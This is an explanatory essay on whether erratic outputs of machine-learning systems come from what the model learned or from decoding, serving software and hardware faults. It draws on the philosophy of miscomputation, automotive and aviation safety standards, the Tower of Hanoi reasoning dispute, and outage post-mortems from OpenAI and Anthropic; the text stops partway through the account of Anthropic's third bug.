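# Whether erratic outputs of machine-learning systems reflect what the system learned

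## What a trained model decides, and what else shapes its output

Machine-learning systems, such as chatbots, image classifiers and software agents, are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only partly from instructions that a programmer wrote. They sometimes produce erratic outputs, which look random, runaway or unrelated to the task, and it is often unclear whether these outputs reflect what the system learned. Two cases involving OpenAI's models looked like malfunctions, but only the second came from learning. In February 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered users with nonsensical strings of words, which OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed to a bug in the software that ran the model. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*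 (2026) traced this habit to training that had rewarded metaphors about creatures.

### From a text to the next word

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary, and the software first splits the input into them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual size of that vocabulary as roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries.

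The model then uses its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. The network compresses the context (all the tokens so far) into one vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the context's. Contexts that tend to be followed by similar text end up with nearby vectors, so what the model learned from one sentence carries over to sentences that never occurred in its training data.

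Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give it in this form:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At temperature 1, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5, every logit doubles before the exponential, and the probabilities become about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2, they flatten to about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Temperature changes how often lower-ranked tokens are chosen without changing the ranking.

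The mapping that the trained weights fix, from a context to a set of probabilities, is the model's learned function. (Temperature is a setting that an operator can change afterwards, so the learned function proper is the mapping at temperature 1.)

The model's computation ends in a probability for every token. Aboulalaâ calls choosing one of them "a separate decision problem". A decoding rule, which is not part of the model's weights, makes that choice. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Plain sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the example at temperature 1 the third token comes up about one time in ten. Two common compromises, top-k and top-p sampling, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities; with k = 2 the third token drops out and the other two rise to about 0.73 and 0.27.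 Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, which here leaves the same two. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that greedy decoding gives the same text every time for the same input, while a k or p that is too large can produce degenerate text.

Cutting off the tail helps because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, even tokens that would be absurd in context. If these implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step (Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure), the chance of drawing at least one in a 500-token answer is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, which is almost 1. A strange word can therefore appear even though the learned function gave it a very low probability.

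Decoding rules also have their own objectives. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that greedy decoding and temperature sampling are both exact solutions to one optimisation problem, which balances the expected score of the chosen token against a regularising term. In temperature sampling, that term favours spreading probability across more tokens. Whoever runs the model sets the balance, and may set it differently for each product without changing the model's weights.

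After the decoding rule picks a token, the token joins the context, and the model computes the next token from this longer context with the same weights. If sampling happens to pick an unlikely word that is off topic, that word becomes part of the model's input, and the text can drift further from the topic even if no later draw is unlikely.

So-called reasoning models use the same loop to write a chain of thought, text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and judged coffee beans the best fit. The extra text often helps on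 hard problems, though the report notes that it can also be irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive.

### The software around the model

The *International AI Safety Report* treats GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. The serving stack is the software and hardware that run a trained model for users. It includes the software that routes requests, the numerical code that does the model's arithmetic on chips, and any instructions the operator adds to the user's text.

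Decoding usually happens in the serving software too. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes the token sampler as one component of this software, along with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by using a separate process, such as a small language model, to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then processes the predicted tokens in parallel.

The stack also shapes the input. The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that a developer who sends a request to OpenAI's servers does not write the exact prompt that reaches the model. The server assembles the prompt, starting with a system message whose content it controls, then adding tool descriptions, the application's instructions and the conversation. Two people who type the same question into two products may thus give the same weights quite different contexts. When one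 of them gets a bizarre reply, the weights may have computed what they always compute for that context, and the oddity may come from text the user never saw.

An execution fault is an error in running the model that makes its output differ from what a correct run of the same weights on the same input would give. The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024 was an example. A correct run can produce an unlucky draw from the tail of the model's output distribution, so such a draw is not an execution fault.

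### Image classifiers and agents

An image classifier has a much shorter path from input to output. In the standard set-up, which *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* (2024) describes, it takes one image, computes a logit for each class, and applies softmax. The software then usually reports the most likely class. That involves no random draw, and no output feeds back into the input, so an absurd label on a plain photograph has fewer possible causes.

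The probabilities that the classifier gives to the wrong classes are informative because even its mistakes follow a pattern, which comes from what the network learned about how things look. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier very rarely mistakes a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it makes that mistake many times more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot.

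Agents add steps between a user's request and the final output. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to run commands or search the web. Bolin describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program sends the prompt to the model, and the model's output either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model answers the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long for the model's context window (the maximum number of tokens it can process at once), the program replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues.

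By the fiftieth call, most of the context may consist of command output, the model's own earlier tokens and a summary of earlier steps. The agent also changes files on somebody's computer, so a bad step has consequences beyond the text. An action that looks unprovoked to the user, who remembers only the original request, may be a predictable response to something in the twentieth file the agent opened. It may also come from the weights, the decoding rule or a flaw in the summary, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the action alone.

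### How training sets the weights

Training starts from weights that produce nothing useful and changes them in small steps. For a language model the basic measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the loss is about 0.42 if the text went on with the first token and about 2.32 if it went on with the third. The training software averages this loss over a small random batch of text, computes how the average would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

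$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the average loss on the batch, and $\eta$ for the step size. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and training repeats the step on batch after batch until the developers stop it.

Pre-training applies this to an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The base model learns to give a likely continuation, which can be false. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the loss refers to the world, so a high probability marks a sentence as typical, whether or not it is correct.

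Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical application. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives scores that reward the desirable ones and penalise the rest. This makes outputs like the rewarded ones more probable, which is how the goblins entered the outputs. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of the answer.

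Developers choose the data, the loss and the rewards, and the search determines the weights. Nobody writes a rule into the model at any of these stages. Aboulalaâ points out that the search may not reach the best possible weights, and that two different sets of weights can define the same function, for example if they differ only in the order of some internal units. It therefore makes little sense to equate what a model learned with one particular set of weights.

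### Three meanings of "decision procedure"

People who argue about failures have at least three candidates in mind for the model's decision procedure, if it is not the list of numbers.

In the plainest sense, what a network has learned is its input-output function. Hinton and colleagues define the knowledge in a trained network as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", and their experiments show that much of a network's way of generalising can be transferred to another network with different weights. A large network they trained on handwritten digits made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the digits in the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In a further test, they left every 3 out of the data used for the transfer. After they corrected a single setting, the bias for the class "3", the smaller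 network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

Other researchers mean the internal computation, the steps by which the network gets from input to output. Two networks can give the same answer to every input but compute it differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic by which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Some networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles, a method called Clock. Others, with a slightly different architecture, use a qualitatively different method called Pizza, often running several imperfect copies of it at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. So whether two networks compute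 "the same way" depends on how detailed the description of the computation is.

"Decision rule" can also mean the aim or rule that summarises a model's behaviour, in the form of a short description that predicts the learned function's outputs over many inputs, including ones not used to write the description. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from experiments by McCoy and colleagues. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely word sequences.

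This vocabulary draws heavily on the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses and from its physical implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies these levels to trained models and places a system's goal on the top level with its inputs and outputs. For studying failures, it seems better to separate the goal from the inputs and outputs, because the function that training produced may differ from the goal that developers trained for. The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that some earlier work used it for the learning algorithm that trained the network, rather than the algorithm that the trained network runs.

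People who agree on every fact about GPT-4's miscounting can still disagree about whether the wrong count expresses the model's decision procedure, because they may mean different things by that term. If they mean the input-output function, the wrong count does express it, since the trained weights repeatedly give wrong answers on such lists. If they mean the internal computation, they have to suspend judgement, because the accuracy figures are compatible both with a network that never counts and with one that counts correctly at some stage and then replaces the result with a more familiar number. If they mean the summary rule, the answer depends on which rule they have in mind, since the wrong count violates "count the letters" but fits "prefer the common number" rather well. Ku and colleagues add a caution from cognitive science, which distinguishes competence (the underlying ability) from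 performance on a given occasion. A wrong answer may be due as much to the wording of the question as to any missing ability, and the same weights might have produced the right count if the question had been worded differently.

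## Whether a learned model can malfunction

Something malfunctions when it falls short of a standard. For a toaster, the designer sets the standard. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about what sets it for a computer program, and several conclude that a program, strictly speaking, cannot malfunction. Most of them had hand-written software in mind. The problem is harder for learned models because nobody wrote down the function that the weights compute.

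### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing (1950) answered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing errors of functioning from errors of conclusion, a distinction later writers rely on. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion, such as typing a false equation, can occur in a machine with no broken parts, but only if people attach some meaning to its output.

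Philosophers often discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and so cannot make errors of functioning, because they have no parts to break. Turing thought this was the only sense in which machines never make mistakes. He saw no reason why they could not make errors of conclusion. One of his examples is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, a method that must sometimes lead to wrong results. This description fits machine learning, since a model that generalises from examples will sometimes generalise wrongly even when its hardware works correctly.

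The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024 fits neither category well, because it was caused by a software bug, not a broken part or a wrong inference. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero published a finer classification in 2013, which Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) summarise in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*. It describes a computing system on several levels (purpose, design, algorithm, code and running hardware), each of which should match the one above it. "Mistakes" are conceptual errors, as when a designer misunderstands what the client wants. "Failures" are material errors, such as a wrongly formulated requirement or a poor implementation of a sound one. "Slips" are errors of syntax or meaning in the code, most of which programming tools catch. "Operational malfunctions" are hardware failures during a run. On this scheme, the ChatGPT bug was a design error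 in the serving software.

### The argument that software cannot malfunction

If people cause every error except hardware failures, it is unclear which errors can be attributed to the software itself. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that almost none can. They start with ordinary artefacts and distinguish a type, such as a model of camera, from its tokens, the individual cameras.

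A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes fails, and other motors of the same type do better. A token misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect that normal tokens of its type lack. For example, a film camera misfunctions if it takes good pictures but overheats. Floridi and colleagues therefore do not count exhaust fumes as a misfunction of cars as long as no comparable alternative avoids them, but they expect that judgement to change as cleaner vehicles spread.

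Both definitions compare a token with others of its type, and copies of a program do not differ from one another in the relevant way. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x and y but mistakenly writes one that adds them. Every copy adds correctly. No copy is worse than the rest, so none dysfunctions, and the fault lies with the programmer. The same reasoning applies to side effects. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file name, boot.ini, that also belonged to the operating system's start-up file, and several thousand computers would no longer start. There was no normal copy of the update to compare the harmful copies with.

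Floridi and colleagues allow one weak exception. A whole type of software can misfunction in comparison with another type that does the same job. Their invented example is a word processor that restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival program does not. Even then, they think the problem comes down to errors in design or specification.

Much of this also applies to learned models. The weights of GPT-4 are a file, and on working hardware every faithful copy computes the same function. A copy that miscounts letters is no worse than any other copy, so by this argument it does not malfunction. The part about blame applies less well, because somebody typed the wrong symbol in the multiplication case, while nobody typed a rule that made GPT-4 favor 30 over 29.

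de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary software. They find two assumptions behind it. "Complete control" means that the engineer determines everything the machine does through the software, and "self-containedness" means that the software is a unit which does its work alone. Modern programs are too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other agents have a hand in creating and running them. A program can therefore perform badly with no hardware failure and no design error. Buda and colleagues agree that the two assumptions fail, but complain that the proposed alternative merely moves the blame to other engineers. In the EVE Online case it ends up with the people at Microsoft whose system did not refuse to delete a vital file.

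The two assumptions look even weaker for learned models, because developers do not choose the function directly and other people and programs supply part of the context. It seems wrong to call every bad output a design error in the same sense as a mistyped symbol.

### The gate that changed its rule

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to hardware. He works mainly with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's theory that a computer is a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule. Piccinini thinks that any good theory of computation must explain how a machine can compute wrongly, and he lists five standards one might judge the machine by: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, the machine as built, the programming, and how people use it.

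Dewhurst argues that none of these failures is a genuine miscomputation. If the machine departs from the designer's intentions or the blueprint, the designer or the manufacturer made the error. If the program is bad or the user gives the wrong command, the machine still does exactly what its instructions and structure make it do. A machine that catches fire has stopped computing, so it cannot be computing wrongly. Physical damage is a harder case when the machine keeps producing outputs.

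His example is an AND gate, a component with two inputs that should give a high output voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a gate can work by comparing the sum of its inputs with a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a low input is 0 volts, a high input is 1 volt, and the threshold is 1.5 volts. Only two high inputs, which sum to 2 volts, exceed the threshold. If the gate's sensitivity drifts until the threshold is 0.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate computes OR.

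Dewhurst argues that a gate follows a rule only in the sense that it responds causally according to its physical structure. If that structure changes so that an AND gate behaves as an OR gate, one may well call the change a malfunction. But on this view the gate isn't computing wrongly, because it now embodies the OR rule and applies it without error. The AND rule exists in the designer's plans, which play no part in how the gate operates.

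Dewhurst considers several ways to resist this. One is to call such cases "miscomputation" anyway, which he thinks is fairly harmless in casual speech but misleading about what computation is. Another is to hold that computation requires representation, so that a state that misrepresents the world might count as a miscomputation. He grants that this would follow but does not accept the theory. The philosopher Tucker instead separates a mechanism's proper function, which depends on its history or its designer's intentions, from its actual function, which depends on its physical structure. A miscomputation is then a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually mean by the word, but he would still restrict "computation" in the strict sense to the actual function.

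Little factual disagreement remains at this point, since everyone accepts that the designer built the gate to compute AND and that it now computes OR. Dewhurst's better reason for avoiding the word is practical. A programming error, a manufacturing defect and a worn component need different diagnoses and repairs, and using one name for all of them makes it easier to look for the fault in the wrong place.

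### Breakdown and intention

Dewhurst's argument relies on the idea that a machine's structure determines which rule it follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke had attacked that idea in 1982, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. His best-known example is "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If somebody has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit addition and quus equally well. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition rather than quus.

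Kripke argues that we cannot answer by pointing to a machine that embodies the rule, because real machines are finite and can break. When a wire melts and an adding machine gives a strange result, we call it a breakdown because we know somebody intended the machine to add. Someone else could have built the same object, melting wire included, to compute a stranger function, so the physical object alone does not determine which of its changes count as damage. Dewhurst mentions worries of this kind in a footnote but does not address them.

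Developers of learned models have precise intentions about the arithmetic. Engineers specify which numbers the software should multiply and add, and how accurately, so a particular run can get the arithmetic wrong. The notion of an execution fault relies on this standard. Developers also want the model to be helpful, or to label images properly, but these aims are too vague to specify an output for every input. For example, nobody intended a particular probability for each of a hundred thousand tokens after each possible context.

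### A model without a specification

Buda and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into three components: the training sample, which is data; the training engine, which is an ordinary program; and the learned model, which results from running the engine on the sample. They argue that the learned model has no functional specification of its own because its function emerges from training.

Errors in the sample or the engine are familiar design errors. An engineer might pair a loss function with an output layer that violates the loss function's assumptions, or forget to set the batch size and get an unsuitable default. The learned model can go wrong in two other ways, which Buda and colleagues call errors of prediction and errors of justification.

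An error of prediction is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth. Some of these are unavoidable. In their notation, the true label is

$$Y = F(X) + \epsilon$$

where $X$ is the input, $F$ is the function that developers would like the model to learn, and $\epsilon$ stands for everything relevant that the input leaves out. Training finds only an approximation of $F$. Even with a perfect $F$, the noise term would leave some errors, and the smallest error rate that any classifier could reach is the Bayes error. If one patient in ten with a given scan has a different disease from the other nine, and nothing in the scan shows which, then any model that sees only the scan will get at least a tenth of such patients wrong. Those errors say nothing against what the model learned.

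Buda and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all classification algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible datasets. The theorem offers less support than it seems to, because real data come from a small and orderly part of all possible datasets, so it gives little reason to expect any particular error from a particular model. The noise term is enough to make some error unavoidable, even without the theorem. Their account also covers the adversarial examples that make an image classifier fail in bizarre ways.

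An error of justification is a correct output reached for a bad reason, as when a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Turing had no equivalent category, since his errors of conclusion required a false output. Errors of justification matter for erratic outputs because a model's successes and its strangest failures can have the same cause.

Whether an output counts as an error also depends on whether it is compared with the world or with the training data. Buda and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that was trained only on men with masculine features and women with feminine ones, and is then shown a man with feminine features. If it labels him female, the output is false but agrees with the training data. If it labels him male, the output is true but counts as an error relative to the training data, which hardly justify it. Buda and colleagues also point out that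 many models can have the same overall accuracy on a dataset and contradict one another on individual cases, so high overall accuracy does not guarantee that any particular output is correct.

To handle such conflicts, they also consider the people who build and use the system. An implementation miscomputation occurs when the data, the training engine or the model carries out the designer's intentions badly. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for. Their example comes from 64 tests of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator between August 2024 and May 2025. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork produced realistic photographs of varied people. A request for a person holding a knife produced cartoonish male figures, including a cheerful tomato, holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the knife request produced realistic photographs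 of people holding knives.

Buda and colleagues suspect an automatic step meant to prevent violent or biased images, and think the kitchen setting made that step unnecessary. Their guess is plausible, but they tested the product from outside, so they could not tell whether the tomato came from the image model's learned function, from the serving stack rewriting the request, or from both. Calling this an instruction miscomputation is correct in that the user did not get a knife, but it does not identify the cause.

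### Faults and insufficiencies in engineering

Engineers who certify cars and aircraft have to work without an agreed philosophical definition of malfunction. The car industry divides hazards between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a systematic fault, such as a software bug, or a random hardware failure. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without such a malfunction, because the intended function or its implementation is inadequate for the situation. A braking system that ignores a pedestrian because of a corrupted memory chip falls under ISO 26262. If the chips and code work as specified but the vision model fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual posture, the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

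This division avoids the dispute over the word "malfunction". An engineer can treat the missed pedestrian as a safety problem, set a limit on how often such misses may happen, and look for the conditions that trigger them without deciding whether the model broke a rule.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a similar difficulty in aviation in detail. Civil aviation sets upper limits on the probability of dangerous hardware failures. It sets no such limits for conventional software and instead requires a rigorous development process, because software errors are introduced during development and careful work should find them. Neither approach fits a learned model well. Once training has stopped, the model is deterministic, always giving the same response to the same input, so its errors are systematic, like those caused by software bugs. But nobody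 can list these errors in advance, so engineers still need a numerical estimate of how often they will occur.

Pai gets one by placing the randomness in the inputs:

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $y$ is the correct response to input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The sum is the probability of meeting an input that the model always gets wrong. A model with nothing random in it can still fail one time in a thousand, if it fails every time on one kind of input that turns up once in a thousand.

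Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system examines twelve camera images of the sign and confirms a detection if the model finds it in at least six. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai derives a requirement that the model miss the sign in at most a tenth of images. If misses are independent, the chance of at least seven misses in twelve images is then about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit. But independence is a strong assumption for a deterministic model processing twelve similar images of one sign. If the model's response were the same for all twelve, the chance of missing the sign would be one in ten, 500 times the limit. The system's safety can therefore depend on whether a failure comes from an isolated bad frame or from something the model learned about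 signs.

Pai lists the missed sign in his diagram of possible causes as insufficient performance, separate from random hardware failure. He notes that including it is unconventional, because such diagrams normally leave out errors in ordinary software.

### If everything the weights compute is the procedure

These distinctions help answer the objection that it is trivially true to say failures reflect what a system learned. If "the decision procedure" means whatever the weights compute, then every output of a correctly run system reflects that procedure, including the right counts, the wrong counts and the rants. The claim would be true however the system behaved, so it would not help anyone predict the next failure or decide what to repair.

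Dewhurst's view strengthens the objection. If a gate with a drifted threshold correctly computes OR, then a machine whose chip corrupts one of a model's weights correctly computes a slightly different function. Every output of every machine would then express that machine's procedure, even if the hardware were damaged.

The objection is sound against the bare claim. A useful version of the claim may still be possible, but it must be falsifiable. The following three questions, which do not come from the sources above, are one way to make it so.

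1. Would a correct run of the same weights make this output likely?
2. Did training shape the part of the function responsible?
3. Does a rule that predicts ordinary behaviour also predict this failure?

To answer the first question, an engineer can run the same weights on the same context with trusted software and inspect the probabilities, or repeat the run many times with the same decoding rule. The standard is the original weights and the arithmetic as written, so a corrupted chip counts as a fault here regardless of one's view of Dewhurst's gate. The answer is no for both ChatGPT's gibberish and an unlucky draw from the tail of the distribution. "Likely" is a matter of degree, so for rare failures it helps to ask whether the learned function makes them more probable in this context than in similar ones.

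The second question is whether the system learned what its weights compute. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and running them correctly reliably produces nonsense. That nonsense reflects the weights, but the network hasn't learned anything yet. Some parts of a trained network can stay close to their random starting values because the training data rarely used them. Evidence on this question comes from the model's history: earlier versions of the weights, the training data, or a second model trained without the suspected influence. OpenAI's account of the goblins is evidence of this kind.

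The third question needs a safeguard because, as Kripke's quus example shows, someone can fit a rule to any list of past outputs and one bizarre failure by adding an exception for the failure. Such a rule predicts nothing, and requiring a decision rule to be short and hold for new inputs excludes it. "Prefer the common number" is a better rule because it can be tested, and equal accuracy on lists of 29 and 30 letters would have counted against it.

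The answers can differ for the same failure. An image classifier might give an image an absurd label every time it runs correctly, and retraining on other data might remove the error, yet nobody can state a rule that connects the error with the classifier's ordinary successes. The failure then reflects something learned, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it expresses a decision rule. A no to the third question is always provisional, because there may be a rule that nobody has found. A yes doesn't show how the network computes its answer internally.

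### Competence, performance and the Tower of Hanoi

A system can also fail for other reasons on a task whose rule it has learned. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point about people in the 1960s when he distinguished competence in a language from performance. English speakers struggle to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because their memory and attention are limited, even though they know the grammatical rules it follows. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. A machine may fail a test because of a constraint the test imposes, and a person under the same constraint might fail too.

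The distinction is easy to abuse, because anyone defending a system can attribute any failure to performance. It is useful only when the supposed constraint can be identified and changed. A 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, shows how hard it can be to do this.

The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, one moves the top $n - 1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the $n - 1$ discs on top of it again. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

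$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs need at least 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The paper presented this as evidence of a basic limit on their reasoning.

Critics replied that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to produce long outputs, because the models had to write out every move. At an assumed ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disc solution takes about 330,000 tokens, far more than the experiments' output limit of 64,000. Even a model that had learned the procedure perfectly would have scored zero. The critics also reported that models could write a short program that generates all the moves, which suggests that the models had learned the recursive procedure in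 some form.

The counter-reply was that the output limit cannot explain the collapse, because the models failed well before they reached it. At the same rate, a ten-disc puzzle needs roughly 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed by about ten discs. The Apple researchers also found that the models' chains of thought became shorter as puzzles approached the point of collapse, leaving much of the allowance unused.

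A model may know the procedure and still fail on long puzzles because it makes occasional errors. If it got each move wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs (255 moves) about 77% of the time, with ten discs about 36% of the time and with twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore fall steeply while accuracy on single moves stays constant. Accumulated errors do not explain the shrinking chains of thought, which look more like a tendency to stop early.

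The answers to the three questions depend on the size of the puzzle. With fifteen discs, a cap on output would cut off even a perfect solution, so the zero score is not evidence about the learned function. With ten discs, the cap does not cause the failure, and if the failure recurs across runs, the learned function makes it likely. Training may well have produced a tendency to abandon long lists, for instance by rewarding brief answers, but the puzzle scores do not test that. One could test it by asking the model for only the next twenty moves from a position far into a long solution. The model should do well if it stops early because the list is long, but not if it cannot track the discs.

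As of October 2026, the objection about fifteen discs still holds because it rests on arithmetic, and the counter-reply about smaller puzzles still holds for the models that Apple tested. Those models date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the puzzle size at which they collapsed is a poor guide to current systems. The remaining disagreement is about whether competence means knowing the procedure, as the short program suggests the models do, or carrying out a thousand moves in a row without help, which they failed to do. A model may have the first ability without the second.

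## Faults in the software and hardware that run a model

An execution fault leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the strange output stops once engineers repair the software or move the model to working hardware. Such faults are the clearest cases of output that does not reflect what a system learned. Users can have trouble telling these faults from bad training because they see only the text.

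### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI released an optimisation that introduced a bug into ChatGPT. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* quotes a reply that asked a user about a "mind-ocean jello type" and drifted into broken Spanish. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind*, the same conversation moved on to the jazz pianist Bill Evans, and ChatGPT then repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping.

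OpenAI traced the nonsense to inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). These kernels gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, which affected the step that picks the next token's number. A wrong number still corresponds to some token in the vocabulary, so the output was real words and parts of words in a senseless order.

OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours later. It did not say how many users were affected or how it ruled out the weights. Its account still contains decent evidence that the weights were not at fault, since faulty weights should have produced nonsense on every GPU configuration, and repairing the kernels would not have stopped it.

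### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is far more detailed and covers three bugs that degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. Anthropic does not explain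 how the long-context configuration changed the computation. The servers may have run the model incorrectly, or they may have correctly run a configuration that worked poorly for short requests.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic does not give the percentage of responses affected.

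The third bug was in the decoding step. Anthropic uses top-p sampling with a threshold such as 0.99 or 0.999, so the software has to find the most likely tokens among probabilities stored on many chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the token ranked first could differ between them. For instance, 0.3000 and 0.3005 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in the 32-bit format. The engineers added a workaround.

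In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method should at worst have been inaccurate about very unlikely tokens, but a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

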